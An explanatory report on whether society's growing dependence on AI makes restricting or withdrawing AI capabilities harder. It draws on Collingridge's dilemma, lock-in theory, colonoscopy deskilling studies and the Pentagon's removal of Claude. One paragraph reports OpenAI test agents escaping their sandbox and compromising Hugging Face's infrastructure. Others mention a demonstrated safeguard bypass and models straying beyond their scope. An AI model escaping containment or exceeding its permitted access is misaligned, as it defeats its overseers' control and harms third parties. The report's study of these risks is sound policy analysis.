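# Whether Advanced AI Becomes Harder to Contain as Dependence on It Grows

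## What does it mean to contain an AI capability, and to depend on it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finding flaws in software. Several companies may sell systems with the same capability, so taking one off the market leaves the capability available in the others.

Governments and AI companies have begun to restrict capabilities that they consider dangerous. A common argument is that someone can still restrict or withdraw a capability while few people use it, but that nobody can, or nobody will, once firms, governments, investors and the public rely on it. That may be right, but people who make the argument often leave "containment" and "dependence" rather vague, and how one defines these terms greatly affects whether the argument holds.

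### What containment covers

"Containment" has a broad sense and a narrow one. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, uses the broad one. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from the book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) writes that a society contains technologies if it can "control, limit, and, if need be, close down" any of them, whether in the laboratory or already in use. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) counts regulation, technical safety work, new forms of company ownership and international treaties among the means. It explicitly sets aside the picture of AI in a sealed box, except for a few things such as rogue AI malware.

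Many engineers use "containment" to mean confining a single system, as if in a sealed box, and it fails when the system gets out. Containment failed in this way in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (recounted in *The Law of Stop*, Perez, 2026). Suleyman sometimes uses the word this way too. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" and applies it to a system that keeps getting smarter.

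A company could confine a model perfectly in the engineers' sense and still sell its services to everyone on Earth. Dependence bears mainly on the society-wide sense, in which containing a capability means keeping it within chosen limits by preventing, restricting or withdrawing it. There are five ways to do that, and they follow the life of a model:

1. Not training the model at all.
2. Training it but not releasing it.
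3. Releasing it, but limiting who may use it or for what.
4. Withdrawing a service that people already use.
5. Recalling copies that other people hold.

Not training a model is the most thorough of these, since nobody can use, steal or copy a model that does not exist. It also requires deciding before anyone knows exactly what the model could do.

A developer can hold back a finished model to test it before release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because the model strayed outside its scope too often in tests, according to Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*, an Albanian-language news report. The company instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says performs almost as well as its main model and follows instructions better. So although OpenAI held back Astra, most of that model's capabilities probably reached the public anyway.

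One episode that Perez describes is the clearest recent case of limits on users, limits on uses, and withdrawal. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one very capable model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, only to a few organisations that defend against cyberattacks or run infrastructure. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter that blocked the bypass.

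The episode shows that a government can get a frontier model switched off. It is much weaker evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and its users had hardly any time to build their work around it. Anthropic also objected that other public models offered comparable capability. If so, the order withdrew two products for a few weeks but left the capability available.

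With each step down the list, the people deciding know more about the model, and more people have something to lose. This is a version of the dilemma named after David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what needs controlling.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a model can be withdrawn or recalled depends on where it is stored. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of ways to share one. At the closed end, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. Progressively more open options let people use it only through an app, send it requests from their own software, or also adapt it through the provider. At the open end, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

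When outsiders can use a model but not download it, the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers that the provider controls. The provider can therefore monitor or cap use, cut off a particular customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and points out that a developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can alter it, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

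An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but nobody can undo the release. Recalling an open-weight model is therefore mostly a theoretical option.

Training a model takes far more computing power, or compute, than running one copy of it. During training, thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) work together for weeks or months, processing an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and a computer running a copy needs only enough memory to hold them and enough speed to work out one response at a time. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only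 a few to run a single copy. A service with a billion users needs a great many copies, which is one reason AI companies build such large data centres.

To prevent training, a government can watch a fairly small number of very large sites, but to stop people from running a model already in circulation, it would have to watch every modest cluster of chips. However, Tse and colleagues write that serving and modifying the largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise, so for now the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

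None of this has anything to do with dependence. If a few hundred hobbyists downloaded a model and no business relied on it, recalling it would be just as hopeless.

### Dependence is a loss, adoption is a count

Adoption is how many people or organisations use a system, and how often. Dependence is how much they would lose if the system went away and they turned to the best substitute they could find. As a formula:

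D = V(with the AI system) − V(with the best substitute)

V is whatever the user cares about, such as income, patients treated or letters answered. D can be very large even with light use if the task matters and there is no substitute, but heavy use does not make D large if the substitute is nearly as good.

Two hypothetical insurance companies, Alder and Birch, each receive 10,000 customer queries a week. At both, the same hosted AI assistant answers 8,000 and staff answer the rest, so the firms are identical by any measure of adoption. But Alder has kept enough trained people in reserve to take over 7,000 of the assistant's queries, while Birch let its people go and could take over only 1,000. If the provider switches the assistant off, Alder leaves 1,000 queries a week unanswered and Birch leaves 7,000. In exchange, Alder pays wages for a reserve it does not need in an ordinary week.

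The example adapts a case from *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a framework for British financial firms that use AI. Shelby sorts AI systems by how a firm would cope without them. Some are substitutable, meaning that the firm could switch to another model or provider. Others are degradable, meaning that the service could fall back on a reduced path, such as staff or a simple rules program. The rest are irreducible, meaning that the service fails without them. Shelby also warns against fallbacks that exist only in documents, such as a manual procedure that nobody has the staff or skill to carry out. The paper calls such a procedure "fictional", and a firm that counts on one is more dependent than its records suggest.

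Being able to switch providers protects a firm from losing a single product, but not from losing the capability altogether. Suppose a rival sells an equally good assistant that Birch could connect within a week. Birch then depends very little on its present supplier, and an order against that supplier alone would disrupt its work for about a week. But if a government withdrew the capability from every supplier, Birch would lose access to the rival's assistant too and would again have 7,000 unanswered customers. Studies that measure how easily firms switch suppliers can therefore understate how much those firms depend on the capability itself.

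AI adoption in late 2026 is very wide but uneven. More than 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's ChatGPT every week and over 100 million pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In a Census Bureau survey covering late September and early October, 24.6% of US businesses of all sizes reported using AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The recent average for firms with 250 or more staff was 40.7%, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

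Evidence on dependence is thinner, and some of it suggests that dependence is still limited. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Firms whose output and staffing had not changed could probably have given up AI at the time without losing much. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had been through its training programme. It found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

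Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 75% of small firms that use AI told the US Chamber of Commerce that limiting access would hurt their bottom line. The Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in that answer. Dependence also means how much firms would lose if access were limited, which the published figure doesn't show.

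### What dependence might close off

Restricting a capability that is already in use takes more than a provider with a switch. It calls on at least four kinds of option:

- **Organisational:** firms and public bodies can carry on their work without the system.
- **Financial:** investors, lenders and the AI companies can bear the losses that a restriction would bring.
- **Public:** voters and users will put up with it.
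- **Legal:** some authority has the power to order it.

The power to shut down an AI system and the ability to manage without it do not always go together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, but finds it harder and harder to act because it has no workable alternative. Conversely, Alder could manage without its assistant, but that would not help a regulator who lacked the power to order a shutdown. Perez found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven of forty AI governance instruments.

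The claim that dependence makes containment harder has three versions, which differ in strength. To compare them, suppose a government restricts a capability when the harm it expects to prevent, H, is greater than the loss the restriction would cause, C.

On the impossibility version, once dependence passes a certain level, no harm, however great, would lead to a restriction that works. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) comes close to this. In its mathematical model, a society that has fully delegated a skill to AI cannot recover the skill through policy alone if it later loses the AI. This falls short of the impossibility claim because a government could still cut off the AI and accept the loss of the skill. In the same model, societies can limit that loss by acting early. When AI performance is high, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than the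 model's baseline.

In the weaker cost version, C rises with dependence, but a large enough H can still outweigh it. Barnett expects the most visible costs of restraint to grow this way, and Sienicki and Sienicki think fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures can lower them again.

According to the third version, dependence has no consistent effect. Wide reliance on AI can raise H along with C, because a failure or misuse then harms more people, who may turn against the technology. Reliance can also prompt firms to prepare for disruption. British financial regulators already require firms to keep important services running through severe disruption, and Shelby argues that this duty covers the AI inside those services. Where firms comply, growing use of AI might come with better fallbacks and a lower C.

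One clear case of a society withdrawing something it heavily depended on would refute the impossibility version, at least as a general rule. Testing the cost version requires comparing capabilities that differ in dependence but are otherwise alike. These are hard to find because a capability that spreads tends to gain users and copies at the same time. If it also becomes harder to contain during that time, the reason may be the copies rather than the growing dependence.

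## Why would dependence make withdrawal harder?

Even a model that nobody could copy might become harder to withdraw as people came to rely on it. Scholars of technology worked out most of the reasons decades before today's AI existed, by studying cars, power grids and nuclear reactors. Their work gives good reason to think that withdrawal gets harder with time. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on what people learn about the technology's harms in the meantime.

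### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University, argued that societies seldom know about a technology's harms while they are still able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

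One of Collingridge's examples was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later the harms were obvious, but change had become difficult.

Collingridge calls the later condition entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the entrenched one, so changing it means changing them too. For instance, once planners have laid out housing and shops for drivers, a government that wants fewer cars also needs new bus routes, and perhaps new shops. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

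Collingridge wrote that controlling a technology is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which is consistent with both the claim that dependence makes AI harder to contain and the stronger claim that it makes containment impossible. But his book also proposes remedies, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies his dilemma to AI, stresses that he did not think it insurmountable. AI may still be a hard case because products reach the public much faster than legislatures can act. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many risks of generative AI have become apparent only after wide deployment.

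### What makes a technology hard to give up

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies with increasing returns, where each new user makes the technology more valuable to the next. This can happen because the makers learn from experience, or because users benefit from sharing a standard. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two such technologies competing for buyers. The buyers have different tastes and arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology worth more to them at that moment.

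Suppose firms are choosing between two AI assistants, A and B. At the outset, half the firms value A at 10 and B at 7, while the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each firm that signs up for an assistant adds 1 to that assistant's value for every firm that chooses later.

At first, firms choose by their own preferences, and the lead shifts between A and B. Suppose that A, by luck, reaches seven customers while B has three. A firm that prefers B would then get 7 + 7 = 14 from A and only 10 + 3 = 13 from B, so it picks A, as does every firm after it.

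At that point, a subsidy of 2 on assistant B would still win over the next firm that leans toward B. Once A has 100 customers and B still has three, the subsidy would have to be more than 94. This is why Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in. The winner need not be the better technology. However, the 1983 paper adds that a large enough subsidy would swing the market and drive the dominant technology out, so a government willing to spend heavily could overcome Arthur's lock-in.

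Buyers in Arthur's model must choose one technology or the other and cannot choose to go without. The model therefore explains why firms get stuck with one supplier, but not why they would struggle to give up a capability they depend on.

Increasing returns can weaken the substitutes for a capability. If fewer firms employ staff trained to do the work without AI, fewer people will train for the job, and the fallback will become worse for everyone. Users also adapt to the technology they have. Arthur describes how employers bought typewriters with the QWERTY keyboard, typists learned it and teachers taught it, until makers of other layouts had almost no market left.

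The benefits of further adoption sometimes level off. In Arthur's model of increasing returns, two competing technologies can then share the market, which leaves society with a working alternative even if nobody planned for one.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a large system tends to keep going in the direction it has taken. A society can shape a young technology fairly easily, but the technology increasingly shapes the society as it matures. *Momentum*, an introduction to the theory, explains that such systems are networks of people as well as devices. Engineers who have trained for a system and manufacturers who have built factories for it have their own reasons to keep it going, whatever its users think.

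In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Hughes recalled that the British for many years rejected large regional power networks, which fitted badly with their patchwork of local governments. He did not conclude that technology is out of control. But the British rejected these networks before anyone relied on them, so the case is decent evidence that a society can refuse a technology early and little evidence about whether it can give one up after coming to depend on it.

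### A five-year example

Collingridge's dilemma involves both what people know about a technology and how hard it is to withdraw. To see how these interact, suppose a government reviews a hosted AI system once a year for five years. Some experts suspect that the system is harmful. If they are right, leaving it in use will do 10 units of harm, and withdrawing it in any of the five years would prevent all of it. If they are wrong, withdrawal prevents no harm.

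As evidence accumulates, the government considers the harm more likely each year. Meanwhile, users build more of their work around the system, so they would lose more each year if it were withdrawn. In year 1, the harm has a probability of 0.1 and a size of 10, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1. As before, the government withdraws the system if the expected harm is greater than the loss from withdrawal.

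| Year | Probability that the harm is real | Expected harm | Cost of withdrawal | Cost with a fallback | Expected harm if harm grows with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 |

With the original costs, the government never withdraws the system, because the cost of withdrawal exceeds the expected harm every year. If the harm is real, a government that knew this would gain by withdrawing in any of the first four years, when withdrawal costs between 2 and 8 and prevents 10 units of harm. By year 5 withdrawal costs 12, so even certainty about the harm would not justify it.

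Nobody in this story is careless. In year 1 the chances are nine in ten that withdrawal would waste 2 units for nothing, and each later decision is also reasonable on the evidence at the time, at least if the choice is between withdrawing now and never withdrawing. (A government might also count the value of waiting to learn more, which the example ignores.)

If users keep a fallback that halves the losses from withdrawal, those losses equal the expected harm in year 1. From year 2 onwards they are smaller than the expected harm, so withdrawal is worthwhile.

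If the costs rise as first assumed but the harm also grows with use, from 10 in year 1 to 15, 20, 25 and 30 in the following years, withdrawal is again worthwhile from year 2. It also becomes more attractive every year. The expected harm exceeds the cost by 0.5 in year 2 and by 15 in year 5, even though the cost in year 5 is six times its year 1 level.

Earlier knowledge would also help. If better testing produced each estimate a year sooner, so that the probability was 0.3 in year 1 and 0.9 in year 4, withdrawal would be worthwhile in each of the first four years with the original costs and harm.

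So dependence blocks withdrawal only if the cost of withdrawing rises faster than the harm that decision-makers recognise. With the original numbers it does, but only just, and there is no general reason to expect real costs and real estimates of harm to follow the same pattern. Evidence that an AI system has become very expensive to remove therefore doesn't by itself show that dependence will block its withdrawal.

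The example is too optimistic, at least in assuming that withdrawal prevents as much harm in year 5 as in year 1. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that when a technology spreads quickly and its effects set off further effects, a late intervention may no longer work, even if it is based on good information. If withdrawal in year 4 could prevent only half the harm, its expected benefit would be 3.5 rather than 7. Withdrawal would then not be worthwhile even with the fallback, because it would still cause a loss of 4.

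Reliance may also distort the government's estimates. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe. They argue that political pressure leads authorities to interpret this uncertainty optimistically, so overfishing continues despite laws against it. If users of the AI system had the same influence and kept the government's estimates one year behind, withdrawal with the fallback would be worthwhile only from year 4 instead of year 2.

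The benefits and harms being compared also fall on different people. Parson notes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are often delayed and spread across the public. A government under pressure from users may therefore give the losses from withdrawal more weight than they have in the table.

### Keeping decisions cheap to correct

Collingridge had little faith in better prediction. He thought that people who develop a new technology decide in ignorance and will make some mistakes, so it makes more sense to choose technologies that make mistakes easy to correct.

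Collingridge called a decision highly "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. The "control cost" is the cost of applying the remedy, which corresponds to the withdrawal cost in the example. Collingridge's main advice was to keep that cost low from the beginning.

Genus and Stirling collect several ways to preserve the ability to change course from Collingridge's books. Decision-makers can keep more than one technical option alive. When they cannot estimate the control cost in advance, they can prefer options with low fixed costs, so they lose less if they change course. They can also build many small units instead of a few very large ones, giving up some economies of scale for flexibility. Collingridge regarded long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised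 infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

Collingridge thought that experts who work for large organisations tend to be too optimistic about the technologies those organisations favour. As a remedy, he wanted critics to keep examining a technology even after it was entrenched. He also warned of a "hedging circle". Energy planners who fear a shortage build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the planners' high forecast of demand comes true. Decisions to prepare for growing demand may therefore create some of the dependence that later makes a technology hard to remove.

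This flexibility is expensive, as Collingridge admitted, much like the reserve staff at the insurance company Alder. Croy's main objection is that people who can't predict a new technology's harms also can't tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. A motor manufacturer in 1908 that had no idea cars would pollute the air could not have worked out the cost of monitoring that pollution.

The objection also applies to the five-year example. In year 1 the expected harm is only 1, so a government that trusted its own estimate would refuse to spend more than 1 on a fallback against that harm, even though the fallback would later make withdrawal worthwhile.

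Croy quotes Collingridge's answer to this criticism, which is that one can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system itself, without forecasting what will happen to it. Croy replies that people do not want flexibility for its own sake, and that to know whether it is worth what they give up for it, they need some idea of how often mistakes will occur and how bad they will be.

Croy is right about the size of the budget, but a fallback is useful against many kinds of trouble. Trained staff, for example, can take over if a government withdraws an AI system, or if the provider goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has a long outage. A firm can justify some spending on fallbacks without knowing which of these will happen.

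Croy also thinks the dilemma is overstated, because most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in some ways in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. Croy proposes something more modest than Collingridge does, which is that at least some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

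Liebert and Schmidt find that Collingridge never says precisely what counts as "early" or "late". They also worry that the criteria, taken strictly, might prevent people from developing new technologies at all. Genus and Stirling, who are more sympathetic, note that small, reversible steps may be too slow for urgent tasks such as dealing with climate change. They suggest that small steps can sometimes add up to a radical change, but concede that this does not remove the tension.

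Ron Johnston objected in 1984 that Collingridge treated technology and society as separate things, with society trying to control technology from outside. Collingridge replied the following year that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional sides. Genus and Stirling call the reply somewhat defensive, though they agree that Collingridge understood how closed dealings between officials and large firms produce inflexible technologies. They think the real weakness is that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain who they are or how they could gain influence over powerful interests.

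### Entrenched technologies that changed anyway

Collingridge drew mostly on cases from the 1960s and 1970s. Parson argues that experience over the following forty years has refuted the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma, which is that nobody can control a technology either early or late. Industrial democracies have greatly reduced pollution from thoroughly entrenched technologies.

The history of pollution control counts directly against the claim that dependence makes withdrawal harder. Parson writes that people who want controls often lose at first, but as an activity grows, so does its harm, and it becomes easier to convince others that the harm is serious. Long arguments over what is feasible also push engineers to find cheaper methods of control. Americans had millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Parson cites estimates that coal-fired power generation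 caused 23,600 US deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls.

These are examples of steering rather than withdrawal. A coal plant with better filters still supplies electricity, so its customers lose much less than they would if it closed. The examples show that a society can change how it uses an entrenched technology, but not that it could do without it. Parson also warns that catching up late works only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

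Improving substitutes can weaken dependence too. In *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, users choose repeatedly between an established technology and a new one, and each is more useful the more people have it. Either can become the standard and remain so for a long time. But the market can shift suddenly from one to the other, and it shifts sooner if the new technology improves faster.

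In the five-year example, the expected harm in year 5 is 9, so a good substitute that cut the cost of withdrawal that year from 12 to 8 would make withdrawal worthwhile. But the substitute would have to lack the harmful capability. Otherwise, the government would remove one product while the capability remained in use.

AI may be harder to control than car exhaust was. According to Parson, societies have had the most success controlling a technology's harms when they already understood how the harm came about, for example through a known pollutant. They have had more difficulty when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers many different things. Parson lists artificial intelligence among the latter.

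The danger from a model's skill at finding software flaws is relatively easy to recognise early, because engineers understand how an attacker would use it and can test for it before release. If AI companions make people lonelier, or AI tutors leave pupils less able to think for themselves, researchers may need years to establish that, while users grow more attached. Even if people depended equally on all three, the disruption from withdrawing companions and tutors would probably exceed their recognised harm more often than it would for hacking tools.

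## Can organisations still work without AI once they have adopted it?

In the five-year example, withdrawing an AI system became harder each year because users built more of their work around it. A single firm can lose the ability to stop using AI in the same gradual way, without anyone deciding that it should.

A third hypothetical insurance company, Cedar, installs the same assistant as Alder and Birch but dismisses nobody. A fifth of its clerks leave each year for ordinary reasons, and Cedar doesn't replace them because the assistant answers most of the queries. After three years, about half the clerks remain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). They handle the unusual cases that the assistant passes on and get out of practice with the routine ones. Nobody updates the written procedure for answering queries by hand.

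Meanwhile, Cedar's engineers connect the assistant to the claims and payment systems, using instructions tuned to one provider's model. They write much of the connecting software with an AI coding tool and accept working code without studying it. If the provider switches everything off, Cedar has too few clerks, an outdated procedure and software that nobody on staff understands. It could fix any one of these problems fairly easily, but the fixes depend on each other. For example, only clerks who know the work can rewrite the procedure or train new clerks.

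*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people who hand their reasoning over to an AI system lose skill because they get less practice. It also describes how people who only supervise the system lose track of what is happening, which makes them slower to notice a mistake or step in when the system fails.

In *Position*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues call the overall result "AI lock-in". They use the term more broadly than Arthur did, to mean that excessive reliance on AI erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, which leaves society vulnerable if the AI becomes unavailable or is compromised. They argue that this is already emerging among individuals, in society and at the national level, and that a service disruption or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They want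 safety researchers to work on it before it becomes irreversible.

Kim and colleagues argue from detailed scenarios, which can show how lock-in might happen but not how common it is. Better evidence comes from people and organisations that have had to work without their AI.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

People who do worse after losing an AI tool may have lost some skill, or they may simply miss a useful tool. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, warn against confusing the two. To separate them, one needs to know how well people worked before they had the tool. If the best substitute for the AI is the same people working unaided, dependence has two parts:

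D = (V with AI − V before AI) + (V before AI − V without AI now)

The first bracket is what the tool adds, and the second is what its users have lost in the meantime.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) gives figures for all three quantities. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

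The main comparison covers 1,443 examinations without AI by 19 very experienced doctors. In the three months before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate on days when the AI was off was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%.

In percentage points, D = (25.3 − 28.4) + (28.4 − 22.4) = −3.1 + 6.0 = 2.9. Taken at face value, these centres came to depend on a tool that had not improved their results. Without it they did worse than with it, but only because their unaided work had deteriorated. (After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the rate with AI was not significantly different from the rate before AI, so the −3.1 may be chance.)

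There are good reasons not to take the figures at face value. This was an observational before-and-after comparison, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so hurried examinations could explain part of the fall. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

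*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial from the same year, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested for the effect and did not find it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before using AI, 31.5% while using it and 30.0% afterwards. Six doctors did worse in the last period than in the first, five did better and two did about the same.

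The two results conflict less than they appear to. The six experienced Norwegian doctors went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the margin of error still allows a fall of about 5 points. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the results may also differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling may therefore fade once the AI is gone.

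For the question of withdrawal, I would normally trust the study that withdrew something.

The Norwegian trial did, which makes it the closer match. But in both studies the AI only assisted the doctors, who still held the camera and examined every patient themselves, so they kept practising. Cedar's clerks no longer answer ordinary queries, and neither study shows how quickly people in that position could start again.

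How people use the tool also matters. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues review a classroom experiment in which pupils with unrestricted AI did much better during practice but apparently worse in a later exam without it, although the exam result is statistically fragile. An AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this problem. In another study, people who had practised writing with AI later wrote better on their own.

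### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment, comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered.

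That recovery is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Italians also made more use of tools to bypass the block, and some of the programmers probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT. In a later analysis of over 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and could do far less than today's coding agents, so the episode is mostly of historical interest.

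### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense had relied on Anthropic's Claude models for much longer than the public had used Fable 5 before it was suspended. Claude was the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Staff used Claude to write software, search large datasets and analyse intelligence. Much of this work went through Maven, a platform run by the contractor Palantir that organises intelligence and helps select targets.

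The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* recounts that on February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. The order came the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies from adversarial countries, such as Huawei.

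A Pentagon memo of March 6 gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to do the same in their defence work. The Pentagon would consider exemptions only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists".

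Staff and contractors soon described the practical problems of dropping Claude to Reuters (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Military Times, 2026). Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers would lose the agents they had made for sifting data. Any replacement would need security certification, which the head of one contractor thought could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

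Substitutes were soon available. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that in the week of the order, Elon Musk's xAI became the second company to win approval for classified use. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon soon after. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

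Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago". He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

On October 5, more than five weeks after the late-August deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The BBC's report, which appears on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also describes continued use through Maven, which is hard to reconcile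 with Michael's account. Michael had reason to make the move look easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so it remains unclear when Maven stopped using Claude.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells the platform in question, so its reassurance is limited evidence.

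### Why the removal took seven months

Some of the delay was technical, because engineers had to certify new models, rebuild workflows and test the results during a war. The BBC quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who took the delay as a sign that such systems "are not just plug and play". Yet the whole removal took a little over seven months, well under the 12 to 18 months that the contractor had predicted for certification alone. People who like a system, or sell services around it, may overestimate how hard it is to replace.

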